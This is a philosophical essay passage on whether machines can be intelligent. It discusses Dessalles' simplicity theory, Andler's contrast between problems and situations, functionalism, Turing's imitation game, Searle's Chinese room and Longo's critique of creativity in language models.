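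On 10 September 2009 the Bulgarian lottery drew the same six numbers as in the previous round. Dessalles makes the less obvious prediction that the repeat would have been less interesting after three and a half months, but that a gap of exactly one year would have revived some of the interest, because "a year ago" is short to say. Ordinary probability theory does not explain this effect.

The theory also explains which features of a situation matter. In *Simplicity Theory and Probability*, Dessalles (2008) imagines six coins that fall in a straight, evenly spaced line. Producing the pattern takes 12 coordinates, but describing it takes 4 numbers. At 6 bits per number, the difference is 48 bits, which makes the pattern as surprising as 48 tails in a row. People don't mention the humidity in the room or the thrower's birthday because these details save no bits.

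The theory's weakness is C_d, because its value depends on what the observer knows. If the balls come out in the order 3, 14, 15, 9, 26, 5, most people will see nothing remarkable, but anyone who knows the first digits of pi will be surprised. People do differ in this way, which supports the theory. But a theorist who sets C_d after seeing what people found interesting can explain anything, so the theory makes real predictions only if somebody estimates C_d independently. Dessalles suggests proxies, such as a cathedral's rank in search engine results, and reports that experiments with participants confirm his predictions.

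Suspicion of fraud could also explain the lottery case. If the numbers 1 to 6 are drawn, people suspect that somebody rigged the machine, and that suspicion is worth sharing. Dessalles's theory can account for this, because rigging would make the draw much simpler to produce, so C_w and the unexpectedness would both disappear. *From Probabilistic Programming to Complexity-based Programming* (2023) treats Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, as a special case of unexpectedness, so the two explanations may be more similar than they seem.

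### How an argument gets going

People also say unsurprising things when they are arguing. Dessalles describes arguing as a procedure with three operations: detecting a conflict, looking for a cause (which he calls "abduction", a term from philosophy), and negating. AcaWiki's *A computational model of argumentation in everyday conversation* summarises his notion of conflict as a proposition that somebody sees both positively and negatively.

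Suppose Claire tells Marc that the living room is freezing although she turned the heating on at noon. The conflict is that the room should be warm but isn't. Marc looks for a cause and suggests that a window is open. If it were, shutting it would negate the cause and remove the conflict. Claire answers that the windows are closed. This rules out Marc's cause but doesn't resolve the conflict, so he looks for another cause and asks whether the radiator valve is shut. It is, so Claire opens it, and they talk about something else.

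If Marc had replied that radiators used to be made of cast iron, he would have been right, and his vocabulary would have been very close to Claire's. But the reply would have been strange, because it would not have addressed the conflict. *A computational model of argumentation in everyday conversation* (Dessalles, 2008) argues that every argument either signals a problem or tries to solve one already raised. Dessalles's procedure accounts for both what Claire and Marc say and when they stop.

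Dessalles was already pursuing the idea in *The simulation of conversations* (1990). He started from recordings of spontaneous talk, wrote down in logical form the minimum each speaker had to know, and had a program called PARADISE reconstruct how the remarks followed one another. An obvious worry is that somebody who writes down the knowledge after hearing the conversation has done much of the program's work. He later conceded something similar in the abstract of *A Cognitive Approach to Relevant Argument Generation*, which states that validating the procedure depends on the quality of the available knowledge. For example, a program with no information about valves will not suggest one, however good it is at detecting conflicts.

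### What was true in 2019

The complaints fit the image classifiers of the time well. A network that recognised melanoma as well as a dermatologist could not diagnose eczema or psoriasis. A Go program would keep playing if its opponent placed two stones at once. A classifier could output "cat" with a high confidence score, but it gave no reason that a doctor or a judge could examine.

Dessalles went too far when he moved from what standard networks didn't do to what networks can't do. In 2019 he wrote that the more jumps a function has, the harder it is for a network to learn. Two years later he wrote that neural networks "cannot learn to calculate" and gave 32 + 73 as an example. The same article opens with GPT-3, which could already do that sum. OpenAI had reported in 2020 that, after seeing a few examples, the model got two-digit additions right practically every time. It got about one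 in ten five-digit additions right, so his comparison to a struggling student who guesses was accurate for longer sums.

Neural networks didn't entirely lack contrast either. In 2017 researchers in Vienna trained a neural network on scans of healthy retinas, had it generate the healthy scan closest to a patient's, and subtracted one scan from the other to find signs of disease. This is very nearly the operation Dessalles describes. It supports his view that contrast is useful, but counts against the idea that it is foreign to neural networks.

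In the published reviews of *From Reflex to Reflection*, one reviewer objected that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, had shown some success at detecting structure. Dessalles replied that networks "can indeed detect structures" and added a reference. The article still describes the number sequence as far beyond AI programs. Another reviewer found the critique of deep learning not particularly original, and Dessalles acknowledged that others had made similar points.

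### What language models changed

By January 2023, language models could explain jokes and correct computer code, which had been unthinkable a few months earlier, according to Télécom Paris's introduction to an article by Fabian Suchanek, a professor there and a colleague of Dessalles (Télécom Paris, 2023). Both abilities bear on Dessalles's list. Explaining a joke requires finding what is out of place in it, and code is highly discontinuous, because one wrong character may stop a program from running.

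The leading models of 2026 handle nearly all the verbal examples Dessalles published, even when the letters or numbers are changed. They also have much of the background knowledge that he thought no extension of deep learning would supply. He recalls learning what a "buffet plate clip for wine glass" was from seeing just one, because he already knew that guests at a standing buffet need three hands. LLMs can draw on the many descriptions of buffets in their training text.

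Dessalles's picture of a network that only retrieves associations learned in advance fits LLMs badly. An LLM's weights stay fixed while it answers, but what it computes depends on the text it is given and everything it has written so far. To add 32 and 73, for example, a reasoning model can write that 2 plus 3 is 5, then that 3 plus 7 is 10, and combine these to get 105. It could have memorized each step, but together the steps make a calculation, which is also how children do it at school. So a machine that works by matching can do things that Dessalles thought required another kind of machine, if it can write down its intermediate results.

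Anomalies in pictures remained difficult for longer. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed leading models images of familiar animals with the wrong number of legs, and the models usually gave the normal number. As in the missing eyebrow example, they missed what was in the picture because they relied on the typical case. The result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about the newest models, but the models tested were far more capable than any Dessalles had in mind.

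*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) also offers some evidence about relevance. It reports an experiment in which AI agents drew together on a shared canvas and used simplicity theory to decide what to do next. The agents often confused a short description with a plain appearance. A blank patch is short to describe, but it is just as easy to produce, so its unexpectedness is close to zero. The agents considered how short the description was but left out the other half of the subtraction, how hard the thing is to produce. People might well make the same mistake if given the formula, but they don't need it to decide what to tell their friends.

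Dessalles does not seem to have changed his mind. Télécom Paris lists a July 2022 interview with him under the heading that current AI techniques have "intrinsic limits". It also lists a June 2023 interview in the newspaper Les Échos, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, under the headline that AI is not *yet* intelligent. There he stressed the capacity to be astonished as the difference. In his theory that means reacting to unexpectedness, so he was restating his 2019 position in plainer words. He has continued to research the same subject, and in 2024 published a paper with G. Sileno on the bias towards simplicity in data that people generate.

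### A missing mechanism and a missing ability

Dessalles's case against neural networks, like Julia's comparison with brains, assumes that a system without the human mechanism for an ability also lacks the ability. That inference isn't reliable. People who cannot form mental images can usually still say how many windows their home has, although most of us would answer by picturing the rooms and counting. Dessalles may be right that people detect anomalies by contrast, but a machine may still detect them in another way.

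People can also make the reverse mistake of concluding from a wrong output alone that a network didn't detect an anomaly. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that people who compare humans with machines learn from comparative psychologists, who have argued for 120 years about how to test humans and animals fairly. A classifier that fails to report a missing nose may have no internal trace of the anomaly, or it may have a trace but no label for it. Researchers can find out which by checking whether the network's internal values differ systematically between faces with and without noses.

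Training can also produce a mechanism that nobody designed. A network can easily subtract one thing from another, and training may lead it to do so if that improves its predictions. Dessalles's list is therefore more useful as a set of things to look for inside a network than as proof that they are absent.

The 2019 article proposes adding dynamic mechanisms to existing networks, and Dessalles expected contrast and complexity drop to be part of the solution "sooner or later". He wrote that progress depended on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict. On his account, a better machine built on those discoveries could be intelligent.

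Dessalles thought it impossible, or at least unlikely, that more data and computing power would be enough by themselves. This is hard to judge because engineers added both and also changed the method. Reasoning models support his general diagnosis to a fair extent, since they improved by doing more of the work while answering. His specific remedy has less support, because nobody had to build a contrast module or a complexity meter. Developers trained networks to write out their steps, and much of what he had called missing emerged in the process.

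## Why does Daniel Andler think machines cannot have human intelligence?

Andler thinks that people have misunderstood what sort of thing intelligence is, and that trying to give it to a machine therefore makes no sense, however capable machines become. Dessalles thinks a machine could be intelligent if engineers found the right mechanisms and built them in, but Andler thinks no such mechanisms exist.

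Andler calls artificial and human intelligence two "enigmas", a word he explains in his introduction with a story about a dolphin. A woman studying a pregnant dolphin learns from the dolphin's signals that she is pregnant too. (Andler accepts the story for the sake of argument.) He counts this as an enigma rather than an ordinary problem because at first we can't see how it is even possible, but he doesn't call it a mystery, which would be beyond human understanding. Solving an enigma takes two explanations. In this case, they would be how the dolphin did it, probably starting from echolocation, and what we had wrongly assumed about dolphins that made it look impossible. Andler offers a pair of explanations for each of his own enigmas.

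### Progress that gets no closer

The enigma of AI is that the field keeps advancing but never seems to get any closer to its goal, a machine with intelligence equal to ours. In *Intervista a Daniel Andler*, the interviewer Bacaro compares this to Achilles chasing the tortoise. The philosopher Boisseau (2024) writes in *Daniel Andler, Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* that people think a task takes intelligence until a machine does it. This happened with chess, and then with conversation and composing music. Andler calls this the "curse of AI", meaning that each advance shows that intelligence was not where researchers had looked for it.

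Andler explains the curse by saying that the target is a chimera. In his view, intelligence is not a definite function like digestion, which an engineer could in principle build a device to perform. Whenever people act intelligently, they use particular abilities, such as remembering a name or following an argument, and each of these seems within a machine's reach. This misleads us into thinking that intelligence is the whole set of abilities, and that AI will have it once engineers have reproduced them all.

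Another possible explanation of the curse is that people keep raising the standard because they don't like to call a machine intelligent. Deciding between the explanations requires a fixed standard. The aims in the Dartmouth proposal are one such standard, and the field has come much closer to meeting them. The target recedes only if it is defined as whatever machines still can't do.

Andler wrote his introduction before ChatGPT, when more people shared the impression that AI's target, human intelligence, kept receding. He added sections on the new language models before the book came out. He told Bacaro that ChatGPT, which produced entirely new texts, had forced him to rethink his long-held view that AI was fundamentally reactive. But the English summary in his CV, which he updated in December 2025, still says that AI "does not come significantly close" to human intelligence.

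The book also considers whether AI lacks some single ingredient. According to Ait Kaikai's (2025) review, Andler examines consciousness, meaning, common sense, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and emotion. None gives engineers much guidance. For example, nobody understands consciousness well enough to write a specification for it, and a chatbot that recognises and expresses emotions still doesn't feel them. Andler ends up dividing human intelligence into two parts, one for solving problems in the strict sense and one for all other mental tasks, which may have nothing in common except that they aren't problems. Ait Kaikai finds this inconclusive, and Andler goes on to look for a positive account.

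### A norm, like courage

Human intelligence is an enigma because we constantly recognise it but can't say what it is. People rank each other by it, and psychologists measure it with tests that have survived much criticism. But when we ask someone what they mean by calling a colleague intelligent, they usually answer with a synonym.

Andler argues that intelligence is a norm we apply to behaviour. Ait Kaikai reports that he compares it to courage. If a woman runs back into a burning house to fetch a neighbour's child, a physiologist could measure her pulse and adrenaline, and a psychologist her tolerance of risk, but none of these is her courage. Had she gone back for her phone, the measurements might have been the same, but we would have called her foolish. The word "courageous" judges what she did, given what was at stake. For Andler, "intelligent" also expresses a judgement, about how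 well a person's conduct fits their world, so scientists who study memory, attention and reasoning separately find no intelligence in any of them.

Such verdicts are more than matters of taste, because people give reasons for them and often end up agreeing, as they do about ethics or a film. But they have no unit of measurement, as length has centimetres. In *Artificial intelligence and human intelligence, with Daniel Andler* (2024), an interview with the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, Andler says that AI is judged by a different, objective kind of norm. Its solution to a problem is right or wrong, and once somebody has checked it, there is nothing left to discuss.

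One difficulty is that people are often called intelligent just for solving problems. The logician Kurt Gödel was so afraid of being poisoned that he would eat only what his wife had prepared. When she went into hospital, he largely stopped eating, and he died of starvation in January 1978. He could hardly have dealt with that situation worse, yet nobody concludes that he was unintelligent. Andler could reply that Gödel was ill, and that illness is a separate matter.

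But Andler and Khamassi make a similar concession about healthy people. They write that someone who obediently pursues the goals set by parents and teachers can show a very high degree of intelligence by becoming a "machine" for solving problems. If so, Andler's norm covers only part of what we mean by intelligence, and he agrees that machines can do the rest.

### Inviting the old aunt

The argument depends on the difference between a problem and a situation, which Andler (2024) defines in *L'éducation avec et sans technologie*. A problem is impersonal and timeless. It consists of a limited set of precise constraints and an unknown that must satisfy them. A situation has a place and a time and belongs to a person, who has to get through it as well as possible.

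One example Andler gave Renaissance Numérique is deciding whether to invite an old aunt to a family party. To fill in the details, suppose Paul is organising his mother's seventieth birthday. The aunt is lonely, she drinks, and last time she insulted Paul's wife. His mother says she doesn't mind either way, in a tone that suggests she does.

Paul can turn parts of this situation into problems, such as which Saturday in June all the relatives are free, or how to seat fourteen people at two tables with the aunt and his wife apart. Each problem has a definite unknown and definite constraints, and a computer will solve it instantly. But Paul had to decide that the seating was the problem. He could have decided that the problem was how to get the aunt home by ten, or how to find out what his mother wants. Or he could have just rung the aunt. Andler says that Paul's intelligence shows in this choice.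 The family will argue afterwards about whether he handled it well, and there is no correct answer that would settle the argument.

In an interview with Forestier for the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, Andler anticipates that AI researchers will ask for the relevant features of the situation and offer to model it. He answers that selecting those features is the part that takes intelligence, and somebody has already done it by noticing that the mother's tone matters and the colour of the tablecloth doesn't. He says it is a category error to suppose that one could give a machine a sense of the situation.

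Andler similarly divides common sense into a stock of everyday facts, which a machine might acquire, and a knack for approaching situations, which he thinks a machine can't have.

The sociologist Huang (2026), in *AI and Human Intelligence*, connects this to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of a situation by acting in it. This fits Paul's case, because inviting the aunt would also make the birthday a reconciliation, or at least an attempt at one, and other things would start to matter. So there was never a fixed list of features that he could have handed over.

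Andler's reply was strong against the AI of the 1980s, when a programmer had to type in the features, but it is weaker against an LLM. Paul can write three rambling paragraphs about his family, including details like the tablecloth, and a current model will usually notice the mother's tone and suggest that he speak to her alone before doing anything else. Andler told Renaissance Numérique that AI cannot begin to turn a situation into a problem, but this looks very much like doing so. He could rightly object that Paul had already selected what to describe. But an assistant with access to ten years of family emails would depend much less on Paul's selection, and Paul himself knows only what he happened to see and what people chose to tell him.

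However much the assistant notices, it has no stake in the party, because it has no mother and won't have to face the aunt at Christmas. Andler's word "situation" thus combines two ideas. The first is picking out what matters, which machines can do well or badly. The second is having something to lose, which a machine doesn't gain by getting better at the first. As models improve, his argument has to rely more and more on the second.

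### What he took from Dreyfus

Andler took the contrast between problems and situations from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1970, soon after Andler arrived in Berkeley, Dreyfus was running a seminar on AI, where the speakers included the philosophers John Searle and Charles Taylor. Dreyfus had discovered phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, during a year in Paris, and was using it to argue against the founders of AI. The seminar led to his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, and Andler later helped with the French translation. Andler told Forestier that he learned from the seminar how hard it is to show that a machine can't think, and that common-sense intuitions aren't enough.

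Dreyfus argued that experts rely on a background sense of what is important rather than searching through combinations of possibilities. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he also expected AI to reach its limits soon. Events sometimes proved him wrong. He had been scornful of chess programs, and in 1967 one beat him.

Andler says he has tried to make the contrast more radical by arguing that AI never encounters a situation at all, rather than merely dealing with situations badly. More impressive machines would therefore not refute his thesis. But the failures of early AI, which were Dreyfus's best evidence, no longer count for much if the thesis would have been true even without them.

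Andler has seen the field up close. In the mid-1980s the office next to his belonged to another laboratory, where Yann LeCun was a doctoral student. LeCun met Geoffrey Hinton at a round table that Andler organised in 1985, and both became pioneers of deep learning.

### Coffee and chicory

In a talk at the World Policy Conference, Andler (2023) said that AI began with two aims, to build a machine that thinks as people do and to automate the solutions to as many kinds of problems as possible. The founders saw little difference between them because they believed that thinking is just the ability to solve problems. Boisseau reports that Andler calls this belief "panproblemism". Andler has long doubted it, and his CV lists a 1987 essay on whether "problem" is a universal key.

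Andler and Khamassi separate the two aims with a pair of terms borrowed from chemistry. A synthetic substance has the same composition as the natural one, and so the same properties. An ersatz has some of the same useful properties but a different composition. Factory-made caffeine is still caffeine, while roasted chicory can replace coffee as a drink but lacks its stimulant effect. Synthetic intelligence would be the same as ours in every respect. Ersatz intelligence would do the same work by any available means, and might do some of it better, as chess programs do.

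Early researchers soon saw how much they had taken on, and they retreated. Andler and Khamassi describe it in three steps:

- They set aside everything that involves an inner life, such as consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's own actions.
- In doing so they gave up on synthetic intelligence, because a true copy of the human mind would have these things.
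- They gave up on generality and wrote a separate program for each task.

Andler counts five retreats in his book. He adds that the field gave up its independence from human intelligence, and also reflection. Judging by the history he gave Forestier, he seems to mean that the builders of expert systems had to extract their rules from human specialists, and that the builders of neural networks stopped taking conscious reasoning as their model.

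Andler and Khamassi insist that these retreats were not a surrender, because they allowed researchers to build things that work. Today's AI companies have reversed one of the retreats by seeking generality again, but they can pursue it without trying to reproduce an inner life. In Andler's terms, they are building an all-purpose ersatz. He grants in his 2024 article that the field could have reached human intelligence by accident after it stopped aiming for it, but he says it hasn't.

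However, the comparison with chemistry favours Andler's side. We define caffeine by its composition, so no other molecule can be caffeine, but we define many other things, such as watches, by what they do. A quartz watch has almost none of the mechanism of a wind-up watch, yet nobody calls it an ersatz watch. Andler and his opponents disagree about whether intelligence is more like caffeine or a watch, and calling LLMs an ersatz assumes it is like caffeine.

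### Which general intelligence does he rule out?

Andler and Khamassi's chapter, revised in October 2025 for a collective volume announced for autumn 2026, gives three definitions of AGI. D1 requires only the ability to do information tasks with a measurable result, D2 the ability to do everything human intelligence can do, and D3 a synthetic intelligence like ours.

Andler denies D3 and D2. The abstract of a talk he gave at the Collège de France takes AGI to mean "human-like or human-level intelligence" that could replace a person in any cognitive process, and calls the expectation of it an illusion. He does not deny that D1 is possible, although he and Khamassi dispute that LLMs have already achieved it. Khamassi does not share all of Andler's position. The chapter attributes to Andler alone the view that artificial and human intelligence are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be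 compared on a common scale.

Denying D2 takes a different argument from denying D3. If having something to lose is part of human intelligence, then a machine with nothing to lose is not like us, and D3 is false. But D2 is about what a machine can do, and a machine may do a job well without having anything to lose.

In his 2024 article, Andler follows the psychologist André Tricot in noting that pupils have to accept a time, place, content and task they did not choose. Getting them to accept these is part of the teacher's situation. Andler concludes that the teacher can't get a solution from AI, because there is no problem to solve. Yet a school can test whether pupils who spend half their lessons with a machine still attend and learn algebra, and the result could go either way. Andler himself writes in the same article that only experience will show what AI can contribute to education.

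Andler's separate argument against D2 is that no substitute is perfect. He told Renaissance Numérique that every substitute breaks down in some case its designers didn't foresee, and that he doubts anyone can find a counterexample. Aircraft can land automatically, for instance, but this doesn't mean that a machine will replace the captain. He calls this an empirical lesson, and it is a reasonable rule of thumb. But a substitute doesn't have to be perfect to replace someone. Electronic calculators have replaced the people who used to do sums for a living, even though their batteries can run out. Captains make mistakes too, and an airline would want to know whether they make more than the machine does.

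Andler also concludes from the lack of a perfect ersatz that no AI system can literally have human intelligence. This doesn't follow from his own definitions, since a synthetic intelligence wouldn't be an ersatz and could be a perfect replacement, as factory-made caffeine is for natural caffeine.

Andler and Khamassi have better support for a gap between D1 and D2 in an essay they quote by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure with a standard test, the less it resembles the complex, context-dependent work of a professional. If they are right, high test scores make AI look closer to D2 than it is, but this gives no reason to think that the gap can never close.

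Some things are beyond a machine only because a particular person has to do them. If Paul owes his wife an apology, a machine can draft it, but Paul has to make it. His brother couldn't make it for him either, and that isn't because the brother lacks intelligence.

### Is it true by definition?

Andler writes in his introduction that only a human being can have intelligence in the human sense. Read literally, this is almost a tautology. A dolphin doesn't have human intelligence, and neither would an alien who settled in France, learned French and did a demanding job well. If "in the human sense" just means "as humans have it", AI researchers can accept the claim without changing their work.

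Boisseau explains that Andler also compares machines with animals, and defines intelligence biologically, as an individual's capacity to adapt to new situations and take charge of them. A situation is always concrete and lived, and it depends on how an agent relates to its *Umwelt*, the biologists' word for the world as a particular animal perceives it. This definition separates living things, including dolphins, from machines. In Boisseau's summary, a machine may really solve problems, but it is "conceptually" impossible for it to face a situation.

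So the norm does apply to animals. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to cross the road when a car is coming. If the dog refuses to move, we call it clever, and we are judging how it behaved in the circumstances. Suppose the car is driverless and brakes for the same blind pedestrian. Its behaviour fits the circumstances as well as the dog's does, and Andler says that intelligence is a norm for behaviour. To exclude the car, he has to add that the norm applies only to creatures for whom things matter, such as the dog, which can get hurt and wants to eat.

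This addition is defensible, but it is the only part of the argument that excludes machines. Calling intelligence a norm doesn't exclude them, because we apply norms to what machines produce all the time. Readers can argue about whether a translation is clumsy, with no objective standard to settle it, regardless of whether a person or a program wrote it.

Andler's own remarks leave open whether things could ever matter to a machine. He told Renaissance Numérique that a situation is what happens to a conscious human being at a given moment. If a dog can be in a situation too, we have to drop "human", and machines are then excluded because they aren't conscious. But when the interviewer asked whether AI could be conscious, Andler answered "yes and no" and said he didn't think we could decide. If that question is open, so is whether a machine could be in a situation, and "conceptually impossible"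 is too strong. A safer claim would be that we have no good reason to think present machines are ever in one.

Andler can also base his argument on life rather than consciousness. He told Forestier that a robot with an AI system on board is not an organism, because it lacks the vital and emotional tie we have to our bodies. He added that some results seem to show that silicon-based life is impossible. These are factual claims that research could overturn. He told Bacaro that he expects artificial life and AI to come together within thirty years and perhaps open up entirely new perspectives. An artificial organism that had to feed itself and avoid damage would seem to have something to lose. If Andler accepted this, his objection would apply only to computers as we now build them.

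### What a functionalist would reply

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature flinch, complain and avoid the cause next time, whether it occurs in neurons or in chips. The founders of AI who wanted a synthetic intelligence relied on a similar idea, which Andler and Khamassi explain with a pocket calculator. If someone presses 3, + and 5, the calculator displays 8, and because we can read these marks as numbers, a purely physical process counts as addition.

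A functionalist would describe Paul in the same way. Paul hears his mother's tone, worries about it, imagines the evening going wrong, and picks up the phone. Each step has causes and effects. Even having something to lose seems to be a matter of function, since Paul has states that draw his attention to threats and keep it there. A machine with states that played all these roles would also be in a situation, as far as anyone could tell from its behavior. If Andler says something is still missing, the functionalist will ask what it is and how he knows other people have it.

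Andler's account suggests an answer. Functionalists look for intelligence among the agent's states, while he takes it to be a judgment about the agent's conduct. We cannot tell from any list of causes and effects whether Paul did *well*. This seems right, but it doesn't help Andler much, because a functionalist can let him decide what counts as doing well and ask only that he apply the same standard to Paul and to a machine that acts the same way.

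Andler might add that nobody knows how to build the ability to behave appropriately. According to his CV, his 2016 book *La Silhouette de l'humain* argued that natural science seems unable to explain our capacity to behave appropriately in most real circumstances, because appropriateness is a norm. But evolution produced this capacity in people without a theory of appropriateness. Engineers who train a network don't need one either, as long as the training rewards behaviour that people judge appropriate.

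Andler sometimes describes intelligence in terms that a functionalist would accept. He told Bacaro that human intelligence is "essentially the faculty given to us by evolution to deal with situations", although his introduction denies that it is a function. The two statements are compatible if evolution gave us a range of capacities and we call their good use intelligence. But evolution produced those capacities piecemeal, so engineers who collect them one by one are not obviously mistaken. In a review of the book, Tremblay (2023) takes Andler to mean that a machine's cognition fills a different function from ours. Engineers can change what a machine is for, so this difference need not be permanent.

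Andler claimed in the introduction to solve both enigmas, but he told Bacaro that he had not completely solved them and hoped to develop the concept of a situation further. A functionalist would ask him what an artificial system would need for something to be at stake for it. If he thinks nothing could be enough, he needs a reason that doesn't also rule out the guide dog.

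## Is imitating intelligence different from having it?

People who accept that a machine gives good answers often add that it only imitates intelligence. Julia, Dessalles and Andler could all agree, but they would mean different things, because "only imitates" has at least three senses.

Imitation can mean recombination, where the system reuses pieces of its training text. If someone asks a chatbot for a wedding toast, it may return the lines about patience and laughter that appear in thousands of toasts online, with the couple's names added. Anyone with access to the training text can test for this by searching it for the lines, or by making up a task after the training has ended and seeing how well the system does it.

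Imitating intelligence can mean getting the same result by a different process. A cricketer catching a high ball doesn't calculate where it will land. She runs so that her line of sight to the ball keeps rising steadily, which brings her to the right spot. A robot might measure the ball's speed, compute the landing point and drive there. If a gust of wind moved the ball, the cricketer would adjust as she ran, but a robot that had computed only once would not. This would show that the processes differ, but no test can show whether the difference matters, and nobody would say that the robot only imitates catching.

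The claim can also mean that the system has no inner life. A chatbot may write "I'm so sorry about your father" without understanding the words, feeling sorry, or having anything to lose if the words hurt. Understanding can be tested if it means drawing the right consequences from a sentence. There is no agreed test for experience, because a system that learned from millions of human descriptions of grief would describe grief well whether or not it felt any. Hecht (2026), in *IA quelqu’un ?*, retells the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 swore that he had glimpsed a mind in the AI he worked on. Google fired him, but transcripts of his conversations could not have shown who was right.

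A system can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. A real parrot repeats what it hears, but it also gets hungry and frightened. AlphaGo played moves that had not appeared in any human game, but hardly anyone thinks it enjoyed playing them.

### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to avoid such questions and judge machines by their performance. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss. If the answer depended on how people use the words, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it, which would be absurd. So he replaced the question with a party game. A man and a woman sit in another room and answer typed questions. An interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator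 will be wrong as often as before.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent takes about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but it would help a machine pass as a person, since instant and perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. The game therefore measures how closely a machine resembles a person, and a very intelligent machine could lose it.

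Turing asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said we needn't worry about it if a machine does play the imitation game well. He treated the different process as a reason not to hold failure against a machine, while Dessalles and Julia use it to discount a machine's successes.

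Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He was about 25 years early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests with GPT-4.5. When they instructed the model to play a particular character, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Turing also expected that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted, but people in France clearly still contradict this.

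Passing Turing's test is some evidence against recombination in the narrowest sense, where a machine only looks up stored replies. The American philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, with every sensible conversation stored in advance. But with ten reasonable choices for each word, there are 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. So a real machine that passes has to work out most of its replies. Passing doesn't show how much intelligence that takes. The computer engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2025), in *L’IA n’existe pas*, a talk in Quimper, concluded from tests like Turing's that some tasks don't need much intelligence after all.

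The game also can't detect an inner life. To the objection that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything, Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either, and that we politely assume they do. This is a fair answer to someone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to someone who points out that other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, whereas a chatbot learned to talk from our conversations.

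### The man in the room

Thirty years later, Searle (1980), one of the speakers at Dreyfus's Berkeley seminar, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that even a perfect performance would not show understanding. The paper starts from a program that Roger Schank had developed at Yale to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but Schank's program could infer that he didn't, because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that the program understood the story.

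Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and the book tells him which shapes to send back for the ones he receives. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and questions about it. The rules let him answer as well as a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either.

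Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines and that something else with the same causal powers could think too. But he claims that running a program is never enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that minds must result from biological processes. The broader conclusion needs further support, because nothing that happens in the room depends on biology.

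The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its supporters accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system does understand it. Searle answers that the man could memorize the book, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would contain the entire system and still not understand any Chinese, so Searle concludes that nothing in the system understands it.

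John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, disagreed with that last step. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that everyone agrees Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but that Jekyll may, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

A simpler case supports McCarthy. Suppose a woman memorises a chess program written as operations on numbers, and nobody tells her what the numbers stand for. She follows it to turn one list of numbers into another, and beats a grandmaster by post. She doesn't know the rules of chess, but the process she carries out plays it well. So her inability to play chess doesn't show that nothing in her can play it, and Searle needs a reason why the same inference should work for understanding.

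Searle answers the systems reply by saying that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He objects that defenders of the systems reply assume what they should prove, but he does the same when he assumes that the Chinese part knows nothing more.

The thought experiment is also persuasive partly because we picture a man with a book. To reply as a language model with 100 billion weights does, Searle would have to do about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word. At one per second, a single word would take him more than 6,000 years. Searle would rightly say that speed makes no logical difference, but it is much harder to be sure whether such a process would amount to understanding. The thought experiment does show that right answers don't prove understanding, but not that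 understanding is absent.

### Hurricanes and probable words

In *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo makes a technical argument for the charge that AI only recombines existing material. After "Marie's favourite dish is", an LLM rates "pizza" as more likely than "wood". If it always chose the most likely word, it would give the same answer every time it was asked the same question. Developers therefore made it choose at random among the few most likely words, and Longo thinks they did so to create an illusion of creativity.

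Longo accepts that the results are unpredictable and often new, but replies that the same is true of hurricanes, which nobody calls creative. He thinks we read meaning into generated sentences much as we sometimes see an aunt's profile in a cloud. In his view, real novelty comes from someone who takes a risk at a particular moment in history. His examples include a jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard in front of an audience, and the astronomers who adopted the Sun's point of view, which he thinks nobody could have deduced from the data.

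The aunt someone sees in a cloud exists only for that person. But a computer program written by an LLM runs or crashes regardless of what anyone reads into it. Randomness explains why an LLM's answers vary, but it doesn't explain why they are good, since a model can still translate and debug with the random choice switched off.

Following a 2023 paper by Reinhard Oldenburg, Longo also wrote that LLMs cannot produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of what one wants to prove and derive an absurdity from it. He thought these proofs required longer chains of connections than current methods allowed. LLMs now write them routinely. He added that every new proof requires new concepts and structures. Since AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, either they can invent concepts or new proofs don't always need them.

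Longo can still say, correctly, that no LLM takes a risk as the singer does, because an LLM has nothing to lose. That would be true even if the machine's melody were completely original.

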